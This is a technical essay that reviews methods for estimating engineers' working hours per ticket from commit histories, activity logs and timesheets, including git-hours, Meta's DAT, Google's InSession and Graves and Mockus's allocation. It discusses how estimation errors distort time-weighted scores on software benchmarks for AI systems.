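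The default estimate ranges from 2 to 12 hours for identical work. The 30/30 setting gives the correct hours for the engineer with 13 commits, but it misses more than two thirds of the hours worked by the engineer with four. With a threshold of 120 minutes, getting 6.5 hours would take an allowance of 10 minutes for the frequent committer and 100 minutes for the engineer with four commits. A builder can't tell which allowance fits which engineer without some measured hours.

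The number of commits per hour of work differs between people and between projects. If it were the same across a test set, these errors would matter less, because multiplying every t by the same factor leaves the time-weighted score unchanged. *Estimating Software Contribution Time from Git and GitHub Metadata* (Stenzel, 2026) cites research by Robles and colleagues, who used commit counts to identify full-time developers on large open-source projects. The count that marked a full-time developer varied by project, and strict review or frequent squashing can make each commit represent more work.

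Gaps long enough to start a new session are also very common. In *Time-Delta Method for Measuring Software Development Contribution Rates*, Bishop (2024) took 60,409 commits, about 60% from open-source repositories and the rest from commercial ones, and measured the time since the same author's previous commit in the repository. That time was under an hour for 28% of the commits and, after rounding, at most four hours for 42%. The other 58% either followed a longer gap or had no earlier commit by that author.

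With a four-hour threshold and the default allowance, git-hours would add about 70,000 hours for the 35,229 commits in that 58% of these data. The gaps before the other 25,180 commits would add at most about 48,000 hours, even if each were as long as its category permits. More than half of the total would therefore come from the allowance, whose default value is a guess.

The threshold can also cause overestimates. If an engineer commits a change, starts a 100-minute training run, works on something else and then commits a correction, git-hours counts the 100 minutes as work on the item. DX would count only 15 minutes, but it would also count only 15 if the engineer had spent the whole 100 minutes debugging.

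### Choosing the settings without measured hours

In *A changeset-based approach to assess source code density and developer efficacy*, a poster for the 2018 International Conference on Software Engineering, Hönel, Ericsson and colleagues tried several git-hours settings on about 1,650 open-source repositories with some 80,000 commits to relate the time spent on a change to its size. They measured size both as a plain count of lines and as what remains after removing comments, blank lines, duplicated code and code that never runs.

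The poster shows three versions of the time estimates. One uses the default settings without filtering. Another, labelled "best-working", uses 480 minutes and filters out noise. The third uses 30-minute sessions, also with filtering, and its times come closest to a normal distribution.

Neither adjusted setting is a safe choice for a test builder, because Hönel and colleagues report no comparison with measured hours. They judged the results by how noisy or regular the distributions of time and productivity were. There is no obvious reason for true task times to follow a normal distribution, since no task takes less than zero hours and a few take weeks.

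The two settings also differ by a factor of 16. On the invented ticket, using 30 minutes for both threshold and allowance gives 2 hours, while using 480 minutes for both gives 25.5 hours. A threshold of 480 minutes with the usual two-hour allowance gives 7.5 hours again. Hönel and colleagues concluded that the time estimates were still too distorted to correlate with any measure of size.

### Estimating isolated commits from their size

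A fixed allowance adds the same time for a one-line correction and a 2,000-line rewrite if both come after a long gap. Buchner and Riehle (2021), in *Calculating the Costs of Inner Source Collaboration by Computing the Time Worked*, tried to correct this by using the number of changed lines. They studied inner source, the use of open-source practices inside a company, and needed to divide developers' time among departments for tax purposes. Their data covered 29,000 commits by about 400 developers at a multinational company.

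Their rule depends on the gap since the developer's previous commit:

| Gap | Share of commits | Time assigned |
|---|---|---|
| Under 6 hours | 26% | The whole gap |
| 6 to 12 hours | 4.7% | A mixture of the rules above and below, depending on how much of the night the gap covers |
| 12 to 36 hours | 22.7% | A working day × the share of the company's commits that usually fall between those times of day |
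| Over 36 hours, or no earlier commit | about 46% | An estimate from the number of changed lines |

For gaps of 12 to 36 hours between commits, the rule estimates working time from when people at the company usually commit. In one example, a developer committed at 19:14 and again at 11:07 the next morning. Few people at the company commit at night, so the 953-minute gap counted as 154 minutes of work. A gap of exactly 24 hours counts as one full working day.

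For the isolated commits in the last row, Buchner and Riehle fitted a straight line:

minutes = 258.58 + 0.0427 × changed lines

In practice this is still close to a fixed allowance. A one-line commit gets 4.3 hours, and a thousand extra lines add only 43 minutes. The line is flat partly because size is a weak predictor of time. Buchner and Riehle found a wide range of working times for any given number of lines. They also had no measured hours to fit the line to, so they used the times that their own rules had assigned to the other commits. Any error in those rules therefore carries over to nearly half of the data.

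Suppose the engineer on the invented ticket last committed on the previous Friday, changed few lines, and works at a company whose commits come evenly through the working day. Monday's first commit gets 4.3 hours and its second gets 1.5 hours. Tuesday's commit gets 3.5 hours, because the gap before it covers 2.5 working hours on Monday afternoon and 1 on Tuesday morning. Thursday's commit gets 4.3 hours. The total is 13.6 hours, about twice the true figure.

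To check the method, Buchner and Riehle interviewed two people from the German Ministry of Finance, one from an accounting firm and three from the company. The people from the company thought the division of time between projects matched reality, but they doubted that the method could time a single commit correctly. Errors in single commits don't matter much for taxes, because they can average out over thousands of commits. But a test builder needs to know the hours spent on individual items, many of which have only a few commits. Buchner and Riehle acknowledge that they haven't determined the error for a single contribution.

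### Cleaning the commit history

Stenzel's master's thesis, written in the same research group, keeps these four cases and tries to repair the data that go into them.

Unpacking squashed commits is the most useful repair for a test builder. For each merged pull request, Stenzel's program checks whether the original commits are on the main branch. If they are, it was an ordinary merge. If they are missing but all their changes appear on the branch under new identifiers, the program treats the merge as a rebase. Otherwise, it treats the merge as a squash and replaces the combined commit with the originals. On the invented ticket, this would restore all four commits.

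The program can restore original commits only while they still exist. Stenzel tested it on the Porsche Design System, the carmaker's library of interface components, but it restored none because the developers had deleted the branches that held the original commits. Stenzel therefore added a smaller repository, the GitHub Actions Runner, where enough of the original commits survived.

The program also removes commits that change nothing or repeat a change it has already counted, such as simple merges. In the Porsche repository, it removed 6,146 of 40,656 commits. The program defines night by each author's local time. When a commit names co-authors, the program estimates each co-author's time from that person's earlier commits, but never gives a co-author more time than the main author. If the main author gets two hours and the estimate for a co-author is three, the co-author gets two.

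Instead of using one line for all repositories, Stenzel fits a new one for each, after removing commits whose number of changed lines is more than four standard deviations from the mean. For the Porsche repository the result was

minutes = 33.59 + 0.0068 × changed lines

A one-line commit after a long gap now gets 34 minutes instead of 4.3 hours. Developers at Porsche might spend less time per commit, but part of the difference could come from how Stenzel rewrote the rule for gaps of 12 to 36 hours. The new rule multiplies the gap by the share of the repository's entire commit history that falls inside it. If 40 of a repository's 40,000 commits fell within the 19.5 hours (1,170 minutes) before the invented ticket's Tuesday commit, the formula gives that commit 1,170 × 40/40,000 minutes, or just over one minute for an hour's work. The program then uses such times to fit the line.

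With this formula and the Porsche line, the estimate for the invented ticket is about 2.6 hours. Buchner and Riehle's original version gave 13.6 hours. The true figure is between the two, and neither method includes a check that would have revealed the error.

Stenzel had no measured hours either, and writes that none exist for these repositories. The thesis instead counts how often an estimate exceeds a plausible limit:

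limit = 480 minutes × 1.25 × max(0.75, gap in days)

This limit allows 7.5 hours for any gap of up to 18 hours and 10 hours for a gap of a full day. In the Porsche repository, 66 estimates exceeded the limit under the original method and 50 under the improved one, a fall of 24%. The improved method also covered 15% fewer commits, so the fall per commit is about 11%. Even the original method exceeded the limit only about once in 600 commits. A limit this generous catches absurd estimates, but it would still accept an estimate of seven hours for a one-hour task.

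The estimates also became less scattered. In the smaller repository, the standard deviation fell from 227 minutes to 56, and the median fell from 60 minutes to 38. (The abstract reports a lower median for both repositories, but the thesis's results show a slight rise for Porsche, from 10.8 minutes to 11.6.) Some of the original scatter probably reflected real differences between tasks, so less scatter does not necessarily mean more accurate estimates.

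The case for unpacking squashed commits and removing empty ones therefore rests mostly on common sense. Both steps bring the data closer to what the engineer did, and someone building an estimator can adopt them without the rest of the method.

### Inferring hours from a working rate

Bishop's dissertation deals with long gaps by estimating how fast developers work. It assumes that a developer whose commits are a few hours apart probably worked for most of the time between them. Dividing the size of such a commit by the gap gives a rate of work, and dividing the size of another commit by that rate estimates the hours it took.

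Bishop's preferred measure of size is the change in cyclomatic complexity, roughly the number of separate paths through the code. Each added "if" or loop usually raises it by one. To get a typical rate, Bishop takes commits with gaps of about two to four hours, removes extreme values and averages the rest. In one example this gives 1.84 units of complexity per hour for commercial repositories. For a commit after a longer gap, the estimate is

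hours = change in complexity / typical rate

so a commit that raises complexity by 9 gets 4.9 hours. If developers really worked for only half of the gaps used to set the rate, the true rate would be twice as high and the estimate should be about 2.4 hours.

The measure also misses a lot of work. An engineer might spend two days finding out that a model needs a lower learning rate (a setting that controls how much each training step changes the model), then commit a change to one number. The formula gives this work zero hours because the code's complexity doesn't change. Bishop also tried counting changed words, but that method gives many hours to a developer who renames a variable throughout the code with one command.

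As a check, Bishop counted estimates longer than the gap since the previous commit, which are normally impossible. They made up 2.18% of the estimates based on complexity and 8.11% of those based on words, which is some evidence that complexity is the better measure. But the check is a weak test of accuracy because it covers only commits with long gaps, where even a large estimate can pass. For example, an estimate of 100 hours passes if the previous commit was a week earlier. The largest estimate was 1,965 hours, close to a year of full-time work for one commit. Bishop attributes nearly all of the most extreme values to merges and other large blocks of code that nobody typed by hand.

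Bishop also compared the distribution of the estimated hours with the distribution of short gaps, and adjusted the typical rate until the two looked more alike. Bishop calls a p-value above 0.05 significant, which is the reverse of normal usage, but a high p-value here means only that the test found no clear difference between the distributions. Two distributions can match perfectly even if every individual estimate is wrong, for instance if long tasks get short estimates and short tasks get long ones. The adjustment also raised the share of impossible estimates from 2.18% to 4.94%. Bishop leaves it to future research to prove that the estimates are accurate.

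### Work that leaves few commits

Commit-based estimates are likely to be worst for tasks where writing code is a small part of the job, which are common in machine-learning engineering. An engineer whose model has stopped improving might read the training code, repeat the failing run, plot the results and test several explanations before changing anything. Git records none of this unless the engineer commits along the way. If the engineer discards three failed fixes, only the fourth appears in the history. Stenzel lists debugging without code changes and time in external tools among the activities that the method doesn't capture directly.

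A larger allowance would help with these tasks, but it would also apply to routine changes. Suppose one ticket took 30 hours of investigation and left three commits on three different days, while another took 10 hours of ordinary coding over two days, with a commit every half-hour. With its default settings, git-hours estimates 6 hours for the investigation and 13 for the coding. If an AI system solves only the coding ticket, its true time-weighted score is 10/40, or 25%, but its estimated score is 13/19, or 68%.

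Builders with access to a team's other records can reduce this bias by adding timestamps from those records before grouping events into sessions. The algorithm works with any event that shows a person was active. A training cluster's log is especially useful because an engineer normally has to start each run. The end of a run doesn't show that anyone was working. Logs from the engineer's editor would also cover much of the reading, but few teams keep them, and an outsider usually has only the commits.

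## Separating active work from idle and interrupted time

The engineer on the invented ticket committed at 14:00 and 15:30 on Monday and spent the 90 minutes in between writing the fix. The timestamps would be the same if the engineer had spent an hour of that time in a meeting and finished the fix in the other 30 minutes. They also wouldn't show a coffee break or a colleague's question about another ticket. To tell these cases apart, a test builder needs a record of what the engineer was doing at the computer, collected during the work.

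Meyer, Barton and colleagues (2018), in *The Work Life of Developers*, installed a monitoring program on the computers of 20 professional developers at four companies, for an average of 11 workdays each. The average day spanned 8.4 hours from first input to last, but the developers used the mouse or keyboard for only 4.3 of those hours. The study treated two minutes without input as the start of an inactive period. Short breaks of 2 to 15 minutes came 2.5 times an hour and lasted about four minutes each. Longer breaks came 3.3 times a day. The paper gives 55 minutes as their total length, but the figures fit an 8.4-hour day only if 55 minutes is the average length of one break, for a total of about three hours.

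The 4.3 hours exclude meetings and other work away from the computer, but include a lot of time unrelated to any ticket. Coding took up 21% of the time that Meyer and colleagues could classify, email 14.5% and work-related browsing 11.4%. Except in planned meetings, developers switched activities after two minutes or less on average, but they often stayed on the same task, for instance when they looked something up.

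The program also asked developers every hour what they had been working on. Many answered "coding" or "emails", and very few gave a bug number. So activity monitoring can show that someone was coding, but not which ticket the code was for.

### How Diff Authoring Time works

Meta has built a system that makes this link. The company calls a pull request a "diff", and Diff Authoring Time (DAT) is its measure of the hours people actively spend on one. According to Beller, Park and colleagues (2025), in *What’s DAT?*, the core of the method works like this for the author of a diff:

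1. Software on the engineer's computer records which application is in the foreground and whether there is any mouse or keyboard input. If the input stops for longer than a set timeout, the time stops counting.
2. A plugin in the code editor records each commit. It is connected to Meta's version-control program, Sapling, so it also catches commits that the engineer makes from the command line.
3. DAT assigns each editor session to the commit that follows it, because any change the engineer makes before a commit becomes part of that commit. If a coffee break splits the work, both halves go to the same commit and the break counts as zero.
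4. DAT ignores checkouts, which load an existing version of the code without changing it. The editor does one automatically whenever it opens, so treating checkouts as commits would send the preceding work to the wrong place.
5. DAT drops a "trailing session", meaning work after the last commit, because no commit contains it.
6. Sapling lists the commits that make up each diff, and DAT adds up their sessions.

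For reviewers, DAT uses checkouts instead of commits, since a reviewer may load a colleague's change without altering it. DAT also counts the time reviewers spend in the review tool. Beller and colleagues don't give the length of the timeout, but they say it is in line with earlier research.

Meta added a rule called Anchor-DAT for tools that have no connection to commits, such as a web page for querying a database. If an engineer uses a coding-related tool just before a session that DAT has matched to a diff, the rule assigns the time in that tool to the same diff. It covers only the few minutes before the session and applies only to tools that Meta's staff have checked by hand.

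Suppose the engineer on the invented ticket worked at Meta, never paused long enough to trigger the timeout, and did everything in the editor except for 50 of Tuesday's 60 minutes, which were spent reading charts in a web browser. DAT would count all three hours before Monday's first commit, including the two that left no timestamps in the ordinary records, but not lunch or the overnight test run. On Tuesday it would count the ten minutes in the editor, plus another five if the charting tool is on the list and the rule reaches back five minutes. With those five minutes, the total would be 5.75 hours instead of 6.5, a reconstruction ratio of 0.88.

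The rule that assigns sessions to the next commit also captures time spent on some failed attempts. If an engineer tries three fixes in the editor, undoes each of them and then commits a fourth, the rule assigns all that time to the commit. But if the engineer commits each failed fix to a separate branch and abandons the branches, DAT omits the time because those commits never become part of a diff. The hours recorded for the same investigation can therefore differ greatly depending on whether the engineer commits the failed fixes.

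Sapling also gives a commit a new identifier whenever someone amends it, and Meta doesn't allow engineers to rewrite history. So two hours spent improving an existing commit are recorded as a separate event, whereas in an ordinary Git repository they may show up only as a gap between two dates on one commit.

### How accurate DAT is

To measure the true hours, Meta's researchers recorded developers' screens from the start of a diff until it merged. They logged every action and its duration, then compared the log with DAT second by second. They selected developers and diffs at random within groups to include small diffs, several programming languages and different editors.

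On about 20 diffs, DAT's average accuracy was over 90%. Beller and colleagues explain this as being within 5% of the true value on average. The two descriptions may not mean the same thing, but the errors are small either way.

The figure may somewhat overstate DAT's accuracy, because the researchers also used the recordings to adjust the timeout, the list of tools and the reach of the anchor rule. When DAT disagreed with the people who transcribed the videos, the researchers often rechecked and found that DAT was right, since developers sometimes switched tasks in less than a second. Checking disagreements can't reveal an error that DAT and the transcribers shared. An average over 20 diffs also gives little information about the worst cases, and a time-weighted score can depend on a few long items.

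The larger check was a one-question survey that appeared in the review tool when a diff shipped. Developers estimated their hours for 968 diffs, and their estimates were generally close to DAT but slightly higher, for both short and long diffs. This supports DAT's overall level, but it doesn't establish how well the two figures agree for any single diff, and developers don't remember their hours exactly.

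DAT assigns some hours to more than 95% of eligible diffs, which is a much weaker claim than capturing 95% of the hours worked.

Beller and colleagues call DAT a floor on development time, because it counts only what they can connect to a diff with confidence. It misses sketching on paper, discussions at a whiteboard, and most of the time an engineer spends writing code in an unsupported editor before pasting it into a supported one. In *The Science Behind DAT, Meta’s Productivity Metric* (2025), an interview published by the developer-tools company Aviator, Moritz Beller says that DAT can't capture pair programming perfectly either. He also says that Meta can now use language models to analyse meetings and match parts of them to diffs.

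The commit-matched hours are closer to a true floor than the total is, because the anchor rule can add a few minutes of unrelated work to the total. Beller and colleagues acknowledge this and let users leave the anchor time out. The missing hours matter to a test builder because a ticket that needed a long design discussion probably loses a larger share of its time than a routine correction does.

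### The two metrics DAT replaced

Meta previously used Code Gestation Time, an unvalidated metric that ran from the start of coding until the diff merged. For the invented ticket, that is 98 clock hours, from 10:00 on Monday to 12:00 on Friday, for 6.5 hours of work. Beller and colleagues object that the metric mixed active work with the technical time needed for release and counted the same hours twice when an engineer had two diffs under way.

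The other metric, Time Spent by Diff, divided all coding time in a period by the number of diffs published. It did measure activity, but it assigned the same hours to every diff in the period. The three tickets from the beginning took 2, 6 and 32 hours. If one engineer did them all in the same period with one diff each, each would be assigned 13.3 hours, and a system that solved only the two short ones would score 67% instead of 20%. Meta needed to compare individual diffs in experiments on its tools, which it couldn't do with an average over a period.

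Meta's old total is still useful as a check, because an engineer's DAT for a period should never exceed their total coding time in that period. If it does, the data or the matching is wrong.

Teams elsewhere could start collecting much of the same information. *Cracking CodeWhisperer* (2025) describes CodeWatcher, a VS Code extension that records when a programmer switches to or away from a file and when they insert, delete, copy or paste text. A small team with one editor would have far fewer tools to support than Meta does. But an extension can't recover the hours spent on tickets finished before the team installed it, so this kind of data is unavailable for most existing test items.

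### Sessions from tool logs at Google

Google's InSession takes a different route. It doesn't need special software on each computer because it reads logs that more than 100 development tools already produce. Jaspan and colleagues group these events into sessions, each meant to cover one uninterrupted stretch of work on a single task. An event joins the current session if

- it happens on the same day,
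- it starts within 10 minutes of the previous event, and
- it shares a task identifier with the session, such as the number of a proposed code change, or neither of them has an identifier.

A second pass merges sessions that this rule should not have split. Suppose an engineer edits the data loader, reads general documentation and returns to the data loader, with no gap longer than 10 minutes. The documentation has no task identifier, but the edits before and after it share one, so InSession merges all three stretches. If the engineer had instead started a different change after reading, InSession would usually leave the reading unassigned.

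Coding time for a change is the total length of the sessions in which the engineer saved files in the workspace for that change. The workspace exists before the change goes to review, so InSession can include work done before then, which an open-to-merge interval leaves out. However, a session runs only from its first event to its last, so it doesn't include, for example, five minutes of thought before the first click.

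To check the results, Jaspan and colleagues asked 25 engineers to keep a diary for one full workday. The researchers compared the diaries with the logs using PABAK, an agreement score that runs from −1 to 1 and adjusts for how common each activity is.

| Activity | Agreement between logs and diaries |
|---|---|
| Email | 0.84 |
| Reviewing code | 0.81 |
| Meetings (15 engineers) | 0.74 |
| Looking things up while coding | 0.70 |
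| Coding | 0.69 |
| Development activity of any type | 0.45 |

They judged the figures for reviewing, looking things up and coding acceptable, but thought the figure for development as a whole needed more work. The logs and diaries disagreed partly because the logs lacked certain tools and all unscheduled meetings, and partly because engineers forgot to write things down in their diaries. People also did two things at once, such as talking to a colleague while tests ran. The scores measure whether logs and diaries agree about what someone was doing at a given time, so they can't be converted into an error in hours for one code change.

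Google later developed a measure of concentration. *Using Logs Data to Identify When Software Engineers Experience Flow* (2023) uses machine learning to find periods of related actions and compares them with diaries and quarterly surveys. Concentration is narrower than active time, since a distracted engineer rereading a function is still working on the ticket.

### When a pause becomes a break

All these methods need a limit on how long a pause can last and still count as work, and researchers have chosen very different ones. *An Exploratory Study of Debugging Episodes* (2021) annotated videos of developers and excluded any interruption longer than five seconds. Meyer and colleagues used a limit of two minutes, InSession uses ten minutes, and Parnin and Rugaber used fifteen minutes in *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*.

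Parnin and Rugaber argue that the choice of cutoff hardly matters for finding sessions, because 98% of their 4.5 million editor events came less than a minute after the previous one. It matters more for counting hours. The other 2% of events followed about 90,000 longer gaps, and only about 10,000 of those separated sessions. The remaining 80,000 lasted between 1 and 15 minutes and fell within sessions, so the average session included at least eight minutes of these gaps, and possibly much more.

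In Meyer and colleagues' data, a 15-minute limit would count the short breaks as work and raise the average day from 4.3 active hours to about 5.4. It's hard to say which figure is more accurate. Meyer and colleagues assumed that many short breaks were for coffee or questions from colleagues, but they also cite evidence that developers often spend inactive moments trying to understand code. A longer timeout therefore captures more of this thinking but also counts some breaks as work. A short timeout probably misses the most work on difficult tickets, where an engineer may study one function for several minutes without touching the keyboard or mouse.

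### The time it takes to resume

After a break, an engineer has to remember what the problem was and which ideas had already failed. Parnin and Rugaber tried to estimate how long this takes, using about 10,000 programming sessions from 73 volunteers and 12 developers at one company. They measured "edit lag", the time between returning to programming and making the first edit.

Edit lag, the time from the start of a session to its first edit, was under a minute in only 10% of the sessions that contained edits, and over 30 minutes in about 30%. Most of the developers at the company looked at between 2 and 12 places in the code before changing anything. Of the 7,492 sessions that lasted at least a minute, 31% contained no edits. A commit-based method with a 15- or 30-minute allowance would miss much of this work.

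Edit lag can overstate recovery time. Someone who makes no edit for 40 minutes may be rereading old work, debugging or thinking about a new task, and the data don't show which. Parnin and Rugaber therefore treat their figures as an upper bound. They also cite research at several software companies in which developers typically needed 15 minutes to recover from an interruption.

Experiments suggest that using the same figure for every interruption would be crude. In *Breaking the Flow*, Ma, Huang and Leach interrupted 20 university participants with on-screen messages and visits while they wrote, read and reviewed C++ code. On-screen messages from someone with high authority significantly increased the time spent on reading tasks. For code review, the effect depended on the combination of messages and visits. But a two-hour laboratory session can't show what happens when an engineer returns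 to a ticket after two weeks.

The evidence on longer pauses is mixed. *Task Interruptions in Requirements Engineering* (2017) draws on earlier research to argue that people need more time to reconstruct a problem after a longer pause, but Ma and colleagues cite studies that found no difference between interruptions of different lengths. Notes may shorten the recovery, though writing them also takes time. DeLine and Parnin surveyed 371 programmers for *Evaluating Cues for Resuming Interrupted Programming Tasks* (2010) and found that they rely heavily on notes.

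The Team Software Process formula counts resumption time as active time, since it subtracts the interruption but not the rereading afterwards. Resumption time should therefore count in a score of the authors' work, but not in a score of difficulty, because two identical bugs would get different weights if one engineer had a more disrupted week.

The engineer on the invented ticket returned to it three times, after lunch on Monday and again on Tuesday and Thursday. If resuming took 15 minutes each time, it would account for 0.75 of the 6.5 hours, or 12%. The exact deduction can't be known, because rereading produces the same editor events as any other reading. The practical option is to calculate the score with and without a deduction for each return and see whether the difference matters.

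### Training runs and long tests

Machine-learning tickets often contain long gaps while a model trains. None of these studies examines machine-learning teams separately, so their findings apply to training runs only by analogy.

An unattended run adds nothing to the ticket's active time, even if the engineer is answering email while it runs. If the engineer spends an hour watching the model's error rate to decide whether to stop the run, that hour counts as active time.

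Developers seem to turn to other things quickly while waiting. *Highly Interactive Testing for Uninterrupted Development Flow* (2025) states that a developer's attention shifts after 10 seconds of waiting, but doesn't measure this. Meyer and colleagues found that the most common sequence of activities was a quick switch to email during coding. They connect this with their earlier observation that developers make such switches while they wait, and they cite another study in which developers kept working while builds ran.

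The existing methods handle waiting badly. InSession's 10-minute rule can count the whole wait as work when an engineer starts a test and returns to the same task 8 minutes later. If the engineer returns after 12 minutes, the rule ends the session and excludes the wait. DAT can miss work during attended runs, because an engineer who watches a chart for 40 minutes without touching the mouse produces the same inactivity as one who has gone to lunch.

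InSession builds sessions only from actions that a person initiates. It leaves out events that happen in the background on that person's behalf, but keeps a record of them so that researchers can study what people do after launching a long-running job. A test builder could treat events from a training cluster the same way.

The cluster's job scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to machines, normally records who submitted each job, when it started and ended, and how it ended. A builder with access to these logs could proceed as follows:

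1. Treat each submission as a sign that the engineer was active, but give the run itself zero hours by default.
2. Look for signs of attendance during the run, such as the engineer opening its charts or cancelling it by hand, and count the time around them with the same timeout as for editor events.
3. Exclude any time when the engineer was active on another ticket.
4. Check what happened after the run. If the engineer submitted a new run with different settings 20 minutes later, some of those 20 minutes probably went into studying the result.

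The scheduler's log can be used to limit the estimate of how long an engineer attended a test run, even without a record of who looked at the charts. Only 2.5 hours of the invented ticket's overnight run fell within the team's working day, so the engineer attended it for between 0 and 2.5 hours, assuming no work at night. The engineer actually spent no time on it, so using the upper limit would overstate the author's 6.5 hours by 38%.

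Schedulers stop jobs that exceed a time limit, and training scripts can restart themselves, so a cancellation or restart in the logs is evidence of an engineer's attention only if a person initiated it. Machine hours can also far exceed working time, because engineers launch many runs at once to compare settings. Forty six-hour runs total 240 machine hours, but the engineer might need only ten minutes to launch them and an hour to compare the results.

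Interactive jobs are the hardest to interpret. An engineer may reserve a machine for the whole day and run commands as needed, so the scheduler records one eight-hour job whether the engineer worked for seven of those hours or for one. Telling these cases apart requires a log of commands or editor activity.

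## Dividing an engineer's time among parallel tickets

Meta's activity logs assign each minute to at most one code change, so parallel work doesn't inflate an engineer's total. Adding up the intervals that tickets spent in progress counts overlapping hours more than once. The invented ticket was in progress for exactly one working week, or 40 hours. If its engineer had a second ticket in progress all that week, the two intervals would add up to 80 hours of work in five days.

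Commit sessions have the same fault when a builder calculates them separately for each pull request. Suppose an engineer commits to one pull request at 10:00, 11:00, 12:00 and 13:00, and to another at half past each of those hours. Under DX's default settings, each pull request gets three hours of gaps plus a 15-minute allowance, which adds up to 6.5 hours for 3.5 hours of work. Pooling the engineer's commits before measuring the gaps reduces the total to 3.75 hours.

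Double counting distorts the time-weighted score because some tickets overlap more than others. Suppose an engineer spends one 40-hour week on ticket A alone and the next on B and C, with 20 hours for each. Counting each ticket's full interval gives all three tickets 40 hours. A system that solves only B and C then scores 80/120, or 67%, when its true score is 40/80, or 50%.

The repair is to make the hours add up:

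hours on all tickets + hours on other work = hours worked

The division applies to the engineer's own hours, even if several coding agents are running at once. It also has to cover all the engineer's work, which may extend beyond one repository. In *The Sky Is Not the Limit*, Vasilescu, Blincoe and colleagues studied programmers who switch between GitHub projects. Someone building an estimate who sees only one of a programmer's projects would divide the whole week among that project's tickets.

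Switching takes time too. In Kohl, Vasilescu and Prikladnicki's *Multitasking Across Industry Projects* (2020), developers in industry reported no effect from switches under three minutes, but after longer ones they felt they had left the earlier task behind. Sarker, Vasilescu and colleagues, in *Socio-Technical Work-Rate Increase Associates With Changes in Work Patterns in Online Projects*, cite earlier work in which moderate multitasking raised productivity. So the same ticket may take more or fewer hours depending on what else was open. The constraint doesn't correct for this, since any time lost to switching is part of the hours worked.

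The easiest way to satisfy the constraint is to split the week equally among the open tickets. This gives the right answer in the example with A, B and C. But the invented ticket took only 6.5 hours of its engineer's time, and an equal split with one other ticket would assign it 20 hours. Dividing the week more accurately requires evidence about which ticket was larger.

### A table of tickets and months

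Graves and Mockus (1998), in *Inferring Change Effort from Configuration Management Databases*, get this evidence from the tickets themselves. They studied the software of Lucent Technologies' 5ESS telephone switch. Timesheets gave each developer's total effort per month, and the change-management system showed when each ticket opened and when the developer last edited code for it. Graves and Mockus used only the timesheet totals because developers reportedly recorded these accurately but had trouble dividing them among accounting codes.

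For each developer, they draw up a table with tickets as rows and months as columns. The column totals are known from the timesheets, and a cell must be zero if the ticket wasn't open that month. The other cells are unknown, and so are the row totals, which are the hours a test builder wants. The procedure is:

1. Spread each month's effort evenly over the tickets open in that month.
2. Add up each row to get an estimate of the ticket's total effort.
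3. Fit a regression that predicts these totals from the developer, the type of change, its size and its date.
4. Rescale each row so that its sum equals the regression's prediction.
5. Rescale each column so that its sum equals the month's known total.
6. Go back to step 2, and repeat until the regression's fit stops improving.

Ten rounds were always enough. The paper's own example has three tickets and four months, with effort in months of work. After step 2 it looks like this:

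| | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket A | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 2.1 |
| Ticket B | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Ticket C | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Known total | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 3.7 |

Ticket A gets the most effort simply because it was open the longest. Now suppose the regression predicts 1.5 months for A, 1.2 for B and 1.0 for C. (These predictions are invented.) Step 4 multiplies A's row by 1.5/2.1, B's by 1.2/0.9 and C's by 1.0/0.7. February then contains 0.43 for A and 0.80 for B, slightly more than the known total of 1.2, so step 5 scales both down a little. After the same correction in every column, the table is:

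| | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket A | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 1.67 |
| Ticket B | 0 | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0 | 1.13 |
| Ticket C | 0 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| Known total | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 3.7 |

At 160 hours per month, the estimate for ticket A has fallen from 336 hours to 267. It is still above the prediction for A because A was the only ticket open in January. Step 4 cut A's January effort to 0.57, but step 5 had to restore it to the full 0.8.

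A cell that starts at zero stays at zero because the procedure only multiplies, so the opening and closing dates have to be right. Developers told Graves and Mockus that they did little work on a ticket before it opened or after the last edit. On a team that often opens tickets late, some early work would fall in a month where that ticket's cell is zero, and the procedure would assign those hours to other tickets.

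Dividing time by week instead of by month would show more precisely when two tickets overlapped. Dividing it by day is riskier, because if a ticket counts as inactive on every day without a commit, an engineer who spends all Tuesday reading code for that ticket gets no hours for the work.

### Results from the telephone switch

The study covered 2,794 changes that 11 developers completed over 45 months. Graves and Mockus chose some of the best developers in one part of the organisation, all with at least seven years of experience. The regression has the form

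expected effort = developer factor × type factor × size^0.26 × 1.21^(years since start)

apart from a constant. They give new functionality a type factor of 1. Fault fixes then have a factor of 1.8, restructuring 1.4, and changes that carry out the suggestions of a code inspection 0.8.

With an exponent of 0.26, a change ten times as large takes only 1.8 times as much effort, so new code would have to be about ten times the size of a fix to take equally long. Graves and Mockus suggest that large changes are mostly straightforward, while even a small one may require a long search for the right place to edit. They prefer to measure size by the number of "deltas", each a recorded edit to one file, but they also describe the exponent as applying to the number of files. It is therefore unclear which measure the exponent belongs to.

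The last factor means that a change begun a year later took about 20% more effort than a similar earlier one (confidence interval 5% to 39%). The researchers interpret this as the code becoming harder to change.

The time a ticket stayed open did not significantly predict its effort. According to the paper, size is probably a better measure, and the organisation required quick repairs even though faults were often difficult to fix. The result is evidence against using intervals as weights, but it is not an independent test against measured hours because the effort figures came from the procedure itself.

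The most and least productive developers differed by a factor of 2.75 on comparable changes, but the difference wasn't statistically significant and may not have reflected skill. A developer who spends more time on duties other than coding has the same monthly total of effort divided among fewer changes, so each change appears to take longer.

### Similar tickets, different hours

To check the estimates, Graves and Mockus asked seven of the developers to rate 10 to 30 of their own recent changes as easy, medium or hard. The estimated effort was significantly related to these ratings after adjusting for differences between developers. It clearly distinguished hard changes from the others, but not easy changes from medium ones.

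That is some support for the method, but a three-level rating can't show how many hours an estimate is off by, or how well the procedure handles two tickets that look alike in the records. Suppose an engineer fixes two faults in the same month, each with one small edit, and has no other tickets. The first fix took 5 hours and the second took 35. The regression predicts almost the same effort for both, and step 5 multiplies both by the same factor, so each gets about 20 hours. A system that solves only the shorter ticket would score 12.5% using the true hours but 50% using the estimates.

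When two of a developer's tickets both begin and end in the same month, the ratio of their hours equals the ratio of their predictions. The timesheets determine the total effort to be divided, but not how it is split between those two tickets. This would happen often, since only 14% of the changes in the study started and ended in different months.

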